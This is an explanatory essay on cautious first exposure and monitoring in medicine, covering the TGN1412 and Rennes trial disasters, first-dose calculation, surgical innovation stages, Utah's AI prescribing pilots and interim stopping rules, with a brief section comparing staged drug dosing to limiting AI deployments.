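On 13 March 2006, a private research unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital gave six healthy men TGN1412 at 0.1 mg/kg and two a placebo. Staff started the first infusion at 8:00 and a new one every ten minutes, so the sixth man to get the drug received it at 9:00. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and that within five hours blood pressure had dropped in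 all six men given the drug. If staff had watched the first man for five hours before treating anyone else, the other five would probably not have been harmed.

Instead, all six had a cytokine storm, a runaway release of cytokines that damages the body's organs. After 12 hours one man could no longer breathe adequately, and by 16 hours all of them were in intensive care. All needed machines to support their kidneys, and two needed ventilators. They survived, but the NZ Herald reported that one lost his toes and some of his fingers. TeGenero filed for insolvency that July.

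Investigators found that the drug was properly made and that staff had followed the approved plan, so the plan was at fault. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the regulator's medical assessor did not query the ten-minute intervals or the use of healthy volunteers. The ethics committee asked about the £2,000 payment and tuberculosis screening, but not about treating eight men in little more than an hour. The committee had received a letter, on TeGenero's notepaper, stating that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be excluded. The danger had therefore been recognised as possible, and a longer gap between volunteers would have cost the company very little.

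### Two ways to calculate the first dose

TeGenero calculated its dose from the monkey results. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a set of slides for an industry taskforce, gives the steps:

1. Take the highest dose that did not harm the monkeys, known as the no observed adverse effect level: 50 mg/kg.
2. Convert it to an equivalent human dose. Researchers usually scale by body surface area, which for these monkeys means dividing by about 3.1: 50 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 16 mg/kg.
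3. Divide by a safety factor. The usual minimum of 10 gives 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero used 160, which gives 0.1 mg/kg.

The alternative is to start from the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, the minimal anticipated biological effect level. Sims estimates this dose for TGN1412 in two ways.

One estimate of the dose comes from laboratory tests in which the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. An adult has about 2,500 millilitres of blood plasma, so 250 micrograms (0.25 mg) would produce that concentration. For a man weighing 70 kg, the dose is between 0.003 and 0.004 mg/kg.

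The other estimate comes from the share of CD28 receptors that the drug would occupy. If *C* is the drug's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors, then approximately

share occupied = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*).

For TGN1412, *K* is 1.88 nanomoles per litre. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg produces a concentration of about 18.7 nanomoles per litre, so the drug occupies 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88), or 91 per cent, of the receptors. A dose of 0.001 mg/kg produces 0.187 nanomoles per litre and occupies about 9 per cent. High occupancy may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but Sims suggests staying below 10 per cent for one that switches CD28 on.

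| Method | Starting point | First dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless animal dose, safety factor of 10 | 50 mg/kg in monkeys | 1.6 |
| Harmless animal dose, safety factor of 160 | 50 mg/kg in monkeys | 0.1 (the dose given) |
| Lowest effect, from cells | 0.1 micrograms per millilitre | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Lowest effect, from receptors | Under 10 per cent occupied | 0.001 |

The volunteers therefore received up to 100 times the dose that the lowest-effect method would have allowed. Estimates vary with the assumptions. Slides on the website of the PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, put the lowest-effect dose at 0.005 mg/kg, one-twentieth of the dose given.

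The results differ so much because the animal method assumes that the drug is about as powerful in monkeys as in people. The safety factor allows for some error, but if the drug barely works in monkeys, researchers learn almost nothing about people from a dose that was harmless in monkeys, and they can't know how large the factor should be. In 2010 David Eastwood and colleagues at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control found a likely explanation. One type of T cell that releases large amounts of cytokines carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys TeGenero had used. The lowest-effect method uses human cells and receptors, so it did not depend on the monkeys being a good model. It also aims for a dose that does almost nothing, rather than the animal method's target of no visible harm. Researchers have better grounds for starting with a higher dose when they understand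 a drug's mechanism well and have seen similar drugs in people.

The lowest-effect method can also fail if researchers choose the wrong laboratory test. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported that, after the disaster, scientists at the same institute added TGN1412 to human blood and saw no cytokine storm. They later produced one by fixing the antibody to a surface. A company relying on the simple blood test could have concluded that the drug had no effect at any dose, so it is safer to calculate receptor occupancy as well and use the lower starting dose.

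A very low starting dose also protects people only if later increases are small. A trial that started at 0.001 mg/kg and raised the dose tenfold each time would reach 0.1 mg/kg with its third group. If it doubled the dose each time, it would take seven increases to pass 0.1 mg/kg. But when participants are seriously ill, small increases may leave many of them with too little of the drug to benefit.

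### One person first: the rules after TGN1412

The health secretary appointed an expert group, led by the molecular medicine professor Gordon Duff, that made 22 recommendations. For trials like the one at Northwick Park, it advised giving the first dose to one person and waiting for any reaction before treating another, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. It also suggested using patients instead of healthy volunteers in some trials. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) lists cautious dosing, information-sharing and independent expert advice to regulators among the group's main themes.

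The Royal Statistical Society also wanted researchers to use the trial plan to justify the interval between volunteers and state how long laboratory results would take. At Northwick Park, staff sent blood samples to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusions, so the results came too late to guide early treatment.

The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The revised version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018 and includes recommendations for trials in healthy volunteers.

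| Decision | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| First dose | Consider both the harmless animal dose and the lowest-effect dose, and normally start below the dose expected to have the drug's intended effect |
| First person | Give the drug to one person in each group before the rest; a second person may take a placebo at the same time |
| Waiting period | Base it on how long the drug stays in the body and acts there, and on how uncertain its effects are |
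| Raising the dose | Set the largest permitted increase beforehand, use smaller steps where effects may rise steeply, and review the previous group's results first |
| Highest dose | Set a maximum exposure, taking account of the point at which more of the drug would have no further intended effect |
| Stopping | Stop after one serious reaction possibly caused by the drug, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group |

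The guideline lets researchers depart from the one-person-first rule if they can give a scientific reason. It also sets no standard waiting period, which is sensible because a wait of a few hours would have been enough in London but not in the trial that prompted the revision.

### BIA 10-2474: a cautious start was not enough

In January 2016 a contract research company, Biotrial, was testing BIA 10-2474 in Rennes for the Portuguese drug maker Bial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances, and Bial hoped it would treat pain and anxiety. The trial had started with a single dose of 0.25 mg. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers then took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. Other groups took up to 20 mg a day for ten days.

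The next six men took 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The man who fell ill first died a week later, and the other five also went to hospital, some with signs of brain damage.

TGN1412 had shown the danger of a first dose that was too high. At Rennes, the first dose was harmless and the danger built up later. By the fifth day each man had taken 250 mg, two and a half times the largest single dose tested. Treating one man first would have helped only if he had started at least five days before the others.

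The trial also used a higher dose than it needed to. A French expert committee concluded that far smaller doses already blocked the enzyme completely, so raising the dose to 50 mg added risk without increasing the intended effect. This is why the revised guideline's advice on maximum exposure matters. Under the guideline, companies should also inform participants of a serious reaction before anyone takes another dose, which would have given the five men in Rennes a chance to refuse.

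*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators attributed the harm to the drug acting on something other than its intended target, the enzyme FAAH. Hundreds of people had taken other drugs that block FAAH without similar harm. A calculation based on the intended target cannot predict such side effects, so researchers need animal tests to look for them. Animal tests of this drug had shown some warning signs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that several animals died when researchers raised the dose to find the most they could tolerate, and that others became weak and uncoordinated at lower doses.

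The US regulator halted trials of all FAAH-blocking drugs. One trial in people with social anxiety stopped for most of 2016. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* notes that many of the paused trials never finished.

### How often phase 1 trials cause serious harm

Disasters on this scale are very rare. Over about fifty years, researchers have reported 12 deaths in phase 1 trials worldwide. The drugs being tested may have caused five of them, or about one death per 500,000 participants.

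Serious but nonfatal harm is more common. An association of British research units recorded 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers between 1992 and 2000, or about one for every 480 volunteers. That figure probably overstates the danger from the drugs, because a serious adverse event can be an illness or accident that the drug didn't cause.

These averages come mostly from conventional chemical drugs, and the Royal Statistical Society warned against using them to reassure volunteers about new biological ones. It obtained the regulator's records of 17 first-in-human trials of biological drugs in healthy volunteers, approved between May 2004 and October 2006. One, the TGN1412 trial, had caused suspected serious reactions. With one case in 17, the true proportion of trials causing such reactions could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to nearly 30 per cent. Phase 1 trials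 had a long safety record, but it provided little evidence about the risks of the first drug of a new kind.

Even a large company's own records may cover too few people to show how likely serious injury is. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) combined 12 repeated-dose trials at Bayer, in which 370 men took an active drug. Even if none of them had been seriously injured, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 120, by the rule of three.

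### What could play the part of dose for AI?

Nobody can measure an AI system in milligrams, but a developer or deployer can limit the first exposure in at least three ways.

| What to limit | A small first exposure | Where the likeness to dose is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | One hospital department | A single user can harm many other people, for example by using the system to attack a computer network |
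| Permissions | Reading patient records but not changing them | Permissions differ in kind, so nobody can simply halve them, and a system can give dangerous advice without any |
| Length of unsupervised work | Ten minutes before a person checks the work | One wrong action can do permanent damage in seconds |

Both ways of choosing a starting dose have rough equivalents in AI deployment. A developer could start with the widest permissions under which the system did no harm in simulated tests, reduced by some margin. This has the same weakness as calculating a human dose from monkey data, because the system may behave differently in real use. Or the developer could start with the fewest permissions that make the system useful at all, such as letting it draft code changes that only a person can apply. The second approach is better when nobody understands why the system passed its tests.

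In the Rennes trial, the drug's effects accumulated, and an AI system's small errors can accumulate in the same way over a long task. A system that completes a hundred one-hour tasks safely may therefore still fail on a hundred-hour task, so the deployer needs to test longer periods of work separately.

A small pilot, like a small drug trial, will probably miss rare failures. When a failure appears, a developer can switch off a system running on its own servers faster than a body can clear a drug, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

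When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. These organisations were to use the model to secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

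On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. It announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards would pass some requests to a weaker model. The earlier restricted release gave defenders about two months' head start, a benefit with no counterpart in a phase 1 trial. It was less informative as a test of safety for general use, because organisations chosen to protect software had little reason to misuse the model. Testing whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker required people to try to break them before the general release.

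## Expanding step by step: how new operations and supervised AI are introduced

A drug company needs a regulator's permission to start a trial and again to sell the drug. A surgeon usually doesn't need such permission to try a new operation, because no regulator licenses operations. Regulators control which instruments and implants companies may sell, but not how surgeons use them. Surgeons and researchers have therefore developed their own stages for moving from the first patient to general use, and officials in Utah now use similar stages for AI systems that prescribe drugs.

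### Why operations do not fit the drug pathway

Operations differ from drugs in that their results depend on the surgeon and the rest of the team. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* adds two other differences: surgeons keep changing a new technique in response to their early patients, and both surgeons and patients often have preferences too strong to accept random assignment.

These differences make a randomised trial hard to time. The health economist Martin Buxton remarked in the 1980s that it is always too early to evaluate a new technology until, suddenly, it is too late. An early trial may test a version of the operation that its inventor has already abandoned. By the time the technique stops changing, many surgeons may be convinced that it works and refuse to randomise their patients.

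The death of Stephen Pettitt shows how much the operator matters. In 2015 he had Britain's first robot-assisted repair of a mitral valve (one of the heart's four valves), at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. Surgeons elsewhere already did this repair with robots, and the conventional operation was routine. But the surgeon had trained too little on the robot, and two experts who had come to guide the team left before the operation was over. Mr Pettitt died within days. In 2018 the coroner found that he would probably have survived a conventional operation.

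### The IDEAL framework

In 2009, surgeons and research methodologists who had met at Balliol College, Oxford, published a set of stages for introducing new operations. They called it IDEAL, for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Laboratory and animal work comes before these, as stage 0. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* notes that the group updated IDEAL in 2019.

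| Stage | Patients | Type of study | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | Fewer than ten, carefully selected | A detailed report of each case | The surgeon tells the hospital beforehand and reports every case, including failures, ideally in an open register |
| 2a. Development | Few, still selected | A study, planned in advance, that records each change to the technique | The surgeon registers a protocol before recruiting anyone |
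| 2b. Exploration | Many, at several hospitals | A larger planned study, or a small trial to see whether randomising is feasible | An ethics committee reviews the study, and surgeons agree on what the operation consists of |
| 3. Assessment | Many | Usually a randomised trial against the standard treatment | An ethics committee approves the trial |
| 4. Long-term study | Ideally everyone who has the operation | A registry | Registry staff look for late or rare harms |

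*Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* summarises the 2009 recommendations that set out the early duties to inform the hospital, report failures and register a protocol. The protocol has to state which patients are suitable, how the surgeon will operate and which results count, so the surgeon cannot easily redefine success afterwards.

*Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes a development study in the Netherlands in which surgeons removed the oesophagus by a new route through the neck. After each operation, they used a form that divided the procedure into four parts to rate the individual steps and note what to change next time. They wanted the technique to become stable enough for other surgeons to copy. A drug trial would normally treat such changes as a breach of the plan, but this study was designed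 to record them.

IDEAL is voluntary. According to *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*, surgeons have not applied it widely and do not always use it appropriately. One difficulty is that the surgeon has to decide beforehand which stage the operation has reached, and an enthusiast can easily conclude that a technique is past the development stage when only its inventor has mastered it.

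### Who approves a new procedure in Britain

Since 2003, the NHS has told doctors to get approval from their hospital's clinical governance committee before using a procedure that is new to the NHS or to their own practice. Many hospitals, including the Royal Brompton, have set up a separate new-procedures committee for this. The Royal College of Surgeons of England, which has no power to stop an operation, published more detailed advice in 2019. The College advises surgeons to get local approval, train with someone experienced, tell patients how often they have done the operation, and audit and share the results.

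The national advisory body NICE has reviewed new procedures since 2002, and now does so within a broader programme on health technology. It examines whether a procedure is safe and whether it works, and traditionally reaches one of four conclusions:

- Hospitals can use the procedure with their standard arrangements for consent and audit.
- Hospitals can use it with special arrangements, which means informing the clinical governance lead, explaining the uncertainty to patients and reviewing every result.
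- Doctors should use it only in research.
- Doctors should not use it.

NICE needs published evidence to review, so it usually can't advise on an operation until after the first patients have had it. Those patients have to rely on the hospital committee.

There is little evidence on how far surgeons comply. Britain has no general register of new procedures, so nobody can count the ones that bypass a committee. The interviews with NHS surgeons described earlier suggest that this often happens because surgeons do not regard a change as an innovation and so see no reason to report it. Surgeons can also receive too little training in a new procedure, as did those in Bath who injured Malcolm Snow with TaTME, the new operation for rectal cancer.

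Norway stopped using TaTME in 2018 after surgeons noticed tumours returning unusually early. A national audit estimated that within about two and a half years, cancer came back in the pelvis in 12 per cent of patients after TaTME, compared with 2 per cent after conventional surgery. The operation had spread to several Norwegian hospitals before any large randomised trial had finished.

### Learning curves and the Bristol heart operations

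Some of the harm from TaTME came from inexperience. Dutch researchers followed the first ten TaTME patients at each of twelve hospitals, and cancer returned locally in 12 of the 120, or 10 per cent. Among later patients at busier hospitals, it returned in about 4 per cent. Surgeons call this improvement with practice the learning curve. Early patients face a greater risk and may not know that they are among the first to have the operation at their hospital.

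A running total can show a surgeon's learning curve, which an overall average hides. After each operation, the surgeon takes the number of deaths so far and subtracts the number an experienced colleague would expect. Suppose experienced surgeons lose 10 per cent of their patients, and a newcomer loses four of the first ten, two of the next ten and one of the next twenty. The newcomer's running total is three after ten operations and four after twenty, then falls to three after forty.

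| Operations so far | Deaths so far | Expected deaths | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 40 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The excess grows, levels off and then shrinks, so the surgeon is learning. If the death rate had stayed at four in ten, the excess would have reached 12 after 40 operations.

The London heart surgeon Marc de Leval used this method on his own results, which he published in 1994. He performed the arterial switch, an operation on newborns whose two main arteries are connected to the wrong sides of the heart. After losing one of his first 52 patients, he lost seven of the next 16 or so. He retrained with a colleague who had better results, and his results recovered. An experienced surgeon can therefore get worse, which is a reason to keep the running total after the learning curve seems to be over.

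A surgeon at the Bristol Royal Infirmary began performing the same operation on newborns in 1992, and nine of the first 13 died. Even if the true risk of death with a beginner had been 30 per cent, nine or more deaths would occur in only about one in 250 series of 13 operations. He stopped operating on newborns in 1993 but continued with older children.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had been collecting figures on the unit's deaths and warning colleagues since about 1990. In January 1995 the staff met to discuss whether to perform a switch operation on Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months. Bolsin objected, but they went ahead, and Joshua died. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit.

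Bristol had plenty of data, but its doctors could attribute each bad year to small numbers of cases, unusually sick children or a learning curve that would soon flatten. Nobody outside the unit had clear responsibility for checking. The learning curve was the most dangerous explanation, because it lets doctors treat every early death as a reason to continue. It is a fair defence only if the surgeon has said beforehand how quickly results should improve and who will intervene if they do not.

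### What a run of safe cases proves

Running totals help less when nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule of three, which put an upper limit on the risk in Dr Kerr's operations, comes from setting the chance of *n* harmless cases, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5 per cent, where *p* is the risk in each case. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

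| Cases without serious harm | The true rate may still be as high as | Chance of having seen at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 500 | 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 167 | 39 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent, or 1 in 3,333 | Over 99.9 per cent |

The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the treatment and the type of patient stay the same, and that someone would have noticed the harm. Some metal hips, for example, failed only after several years, so thousands of good results at six months were little evidence that they would last.

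### Utah's AI prescriptions

*Plans to accelerate innovation in health systems are less than IDEAL* points out that surgery is not the only field where innovations are introduced without control. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only from approved treatments, and "hard stops" block or refer some patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne. Utah has temporarily relaxed its own rules to allow the pilot.

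| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

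The table follows ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one doctor approving the first prescriptions, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. To advance, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and written approval from the state.

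The first 100 cases test the AI's judgement but not how safe it is without supervision, because the doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient. If the doctors agree with 95 of the 100, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. The doctors and the AI could also agree and both be wrong. The doctors appear to work largely from the same photographs and answers as the AI, so a patient who does not know that she is pregnant could mislead both.

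Stage 2 provides the first evidence about unsupervised prescribing. If 500 patients complete it without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. If the 500 include the first 100, only 400 patients count and the rate could be as high as 0.75 per cent. Neither rate would be acceptable for an acne cream, but doctors have prescribed these creams for decades and know they rarely cause serious harm. The pilot has to show that the AI prescribes them to the right people, and 500 cases should reveal any common mistake.

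Stage 2 may miss mistakes that are rare or confined to a small group. If one patient in twenty has a skin type that the AI reads badly, 500 patients include about 25 such people, and even if all 25 have good results, the failure rate for that group could still be 12 per cent. If the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne, the error would probably not be discovered during stage 2, which may last only eight weeks.

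The monthly sample is better at detecting a general decline than a rare error. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one of them dangerous. A 10 per cent sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Over the about nine months left for stage 3, nine patients would receive a dangerous prescription, and the chance of catching at least one in the samples is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61 per cent. Reports of side effects should reveal some of these sooner. A severe adverse event would return every prescription to human review.

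An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, shows how such figures can mislead. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and in 97 per cent of all cases at least one of the two approved. Nobody reported a second review of the approved cases, so this procedure could only raise the score. A fairer benchmark is how often two doctors disagree with each other, which Utah now expects companies to publish, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that doctors agreed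 with Doctronic's AI as often as with one another.

Doctronic was originally going to move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one per drug. That would have provided almost no evidence about any particular drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications, which is a substantial improvement, although 250 safe renewals would still be consistent with a serious harm rate as high as 1.2 per cent.

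In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, arguing that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment. The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. State officials refused to suspend it because a doctor was still approving each renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first phase but not for the later ones. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the state before they are approved.

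Bressman (2026) objects in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that companies choose their own benchmarks, deploy first and promise to study the results later. He wants clinical AI to be licensed nationally and tested for competence before it treats anyone. Utah replies that state officials must approve the benchmarks after advice from outside clinicians, and it has begun independent evaluation of Doctronic. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is also unsettled whether such a system is a medical device that needs federal permission.

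Whichever side is right, the acne pilot lacks a comparative trial. In IDEAL's terms, it goes from the early stages straight to long-term monitoring. Even if the AI always agreed with doctors, Nolla would not know whether patients' skin improves more than it would after an ordinary appointment or with a cream from a pharmacy. Nolla could find out by offering randomly chosen applicants a video consultation with a dermatologist instead and comparing the two groups' skin after three months.

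## Monitoring results and deciding when to stop

Utah's officials decided in advance which results would send the acne AI back to full human review. Clinical trials need similar plans, because results arrive over months or years while patients are still joining. Researchers who wait until the end to check the results may keep giving people a harmful drug, but stopping at the first striking result risks reacting to chance. Large trials therefore usually have a separate group review the results as they accumulate, and its members agree beforehand what would justify stopping.

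### The data monitoring committee

A data monitoring committee reviews a trial's safety and main results at intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967 because they doubted that people who had designed a trial could judge its early results objectively. The main American guidance is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which is meant to replace guidance from 2006 but was still listed as a draft in July 2026. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes shared standards for drug regulators and companies, gives the committees much the same job in its 2025 guideline on good clinical practice.

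The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) usually appoints the members. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. An ethicist may join if the risks are unusually high. Apart from their fee, members should have no financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong known views about the treatment, although it accepts that requiring strict independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers.

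The monitoring committee sees deaths, side effects and benefits separately for each treatment group. Investigators know only how their own patients are doing, and the ethics committee generally sees only combined totals. If a trial has twenty heart attacks, there might be ten in each group, or eighteen on the new drug and two on the old one, and only the monitoring committee would know which. Keeping these results secret protects the trial, because a doctor who heard that the new drug was ahead might stop enrolling the sickest patients, and a sponsor might switch to a measure of success that made the drug look better. Freedman objected to hiding results from doctors, and the committee partly answers that objection by watching the results on the patients' behalf.

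Ideally, the members agree a written charter before the first patient joins. It sets out when they will meet, what they will see and what they may recommend. Usually they recommend carrying on. They can also suggest lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, pausing recruitment, or telling participants about a new danger and asking for their consent again.

The sponsor makes the final decision because it is legally responsible for the trial. It may also know about results from other trials of the same drug. This rule alone gives patients little protection against a company determined to continue, but a sponsor would find it hard to overrule a safety warning quietly. It has to investigate whether the finding must be reported to the FDA, and ethics committees must be told about significant new information.

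American rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm. A short trial may finish before a committee can usefully meet, so the agency suggests planning a pause before each dose increase.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. If a committee looks once at the results for a drug that does nothing, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Each further look raises the overall chance of a false positive, as the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969.

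| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Five separate experiments would give a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^5). The chance is lower with five looks at one trial because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. They measure the evidence with a number called *z*, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. For death rates in two groups of *n* patients,

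*z* = (rate on standard treatment − rate on new treatment) ÷ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the death rate in both groups together. With a single look, a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level.

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same, higher threshold at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls with each look. At look *k* of five, it is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). Both methods keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent.

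Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients, half on each treatment, and its committee looks after every 200.

| Look | Patients per group | Deaths, standard | Deaths, new | *z* | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 18 | 1.99 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 42 | 2.06 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | 63 | 2.53 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 400 | 120 | 88 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
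| 5 | 500 | – | – | – | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A committee that used a threshold of 1.96 at every look would stop at the first, when the new treatment seemed to cut deaths by 40 per cent. It would stop at the third look under Pocock's rule, when the apparent reduction was 30 per cent, and at the fourth under O'Brien and Fleming's, when it was 27 per cent.

Many researchers prefer O'Brien and Fleming's rule because it makes stopping after only a handful of patients almost impossible, and its threshold at the final look is only slightly stricter than in a trial with no early looks. A final *z* of 2.2 would count as success under their rule but not under Pocock's. However, their caution can harm patients by delaying a stop. Between the third and fourth looks, 30 of another 100 patients died on the standard treatment, compared with 25 of 100 on the new one.

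Both rules originally assumed a fixed number of evenly spaced looks at the data. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how a committee can use up the 5 per cent allowance for error gradually, so that it can change its meeting dates and still control the error rate.

### Harm, benefit and futility

A committee may recommend stopping a trial because the treatment clearly works, because it is doing harm, or because the trial is futile, meaning it is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues.

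To illustrate futility, suppose the third look in the example had found 90 deaths on the standard treatment and 88 on the new one. If the standard group keeps dying at the same rate, it will end with 150 deaths, and the new treatment will need 121 or fewer to pass the final threshold of 2.04. At most 33 of its last 200 patients could die, when 60 deaths would be expected on the standard treatment. Having cut deaths by 2 per cent so far, the treatment would have to cut them by 45 per cent from then on. Stopping spares later patients a treatment that probably does nothing for them and frees money for something else.

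The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. This is reasonable because a false finding of benefit can put thousands of later patients on a useless drug, whereas a false finding of harm may lose a good drug but still leaves patients with the standard treatment. Nobody needs to know exactly how dangerous a drug is before refusing to give it to more volunteers. The argument is weaker when there is no other treatment, or when the new drug also seems to save lives. The committee may then need a more precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit.

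A single case is sometimes enough to link a harm to a drug. The FDA gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that doctors can often trace to a drug. But elderly patients have heart attacks anyway, so only a comparison between the groups can show whether the drug is causing more of them.

### CAST: drugs that suppressed a symptom and killed patients

In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and a fatal rhythm can start with an extra beat. The drugs encainide and flecainide reliably suppressed these beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. Some were so sure of this that they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo.

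The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats saved lives. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Of these, 730 took encainide or flecainide and 725 took a placebo. The planners had thought harm so unlikely that they first designed the trial to test only for benefit, though a boundary for harm was added later.

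In April 1989 the monitoring committee recommended stopping both drugs. After an average of ten months, 56 patients on the drugs had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 on the placebo (3.0 per cent), according to the investigators' report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which probably triggered more dangerous rhythms in muscle that was already damaged or short of blood.

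A doctor treating these patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing that the drug was killing some of them. The extra beats disappeared, as intended, and if a patient later died, their heart disease was an obvious explanation. Years of experience could therefore have made doctors more confident in the drug.

CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown the same danger. The researchers stopped that part of the trial in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

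The drugs had the effect their designers claimed, but doctors had mistaken a sign of danger for its cause. Anyone judging an untested treatment, or an AI system that scores well on a test, should ask whether anyone has measured the outcome that matters or only something that usually accompanies it.

### Do trials stopped early exaggerate the benefit?

The apparent benefit in the worked example shrank as more patients joined. This is common, because a committee is most likely to stop a trial for benefit when luck has made the treatment look better than it is. Dirk Bassler and colleagues measured the effect in *JAMA* in 2010 by comparing 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that studied the same questions but did not stop early.

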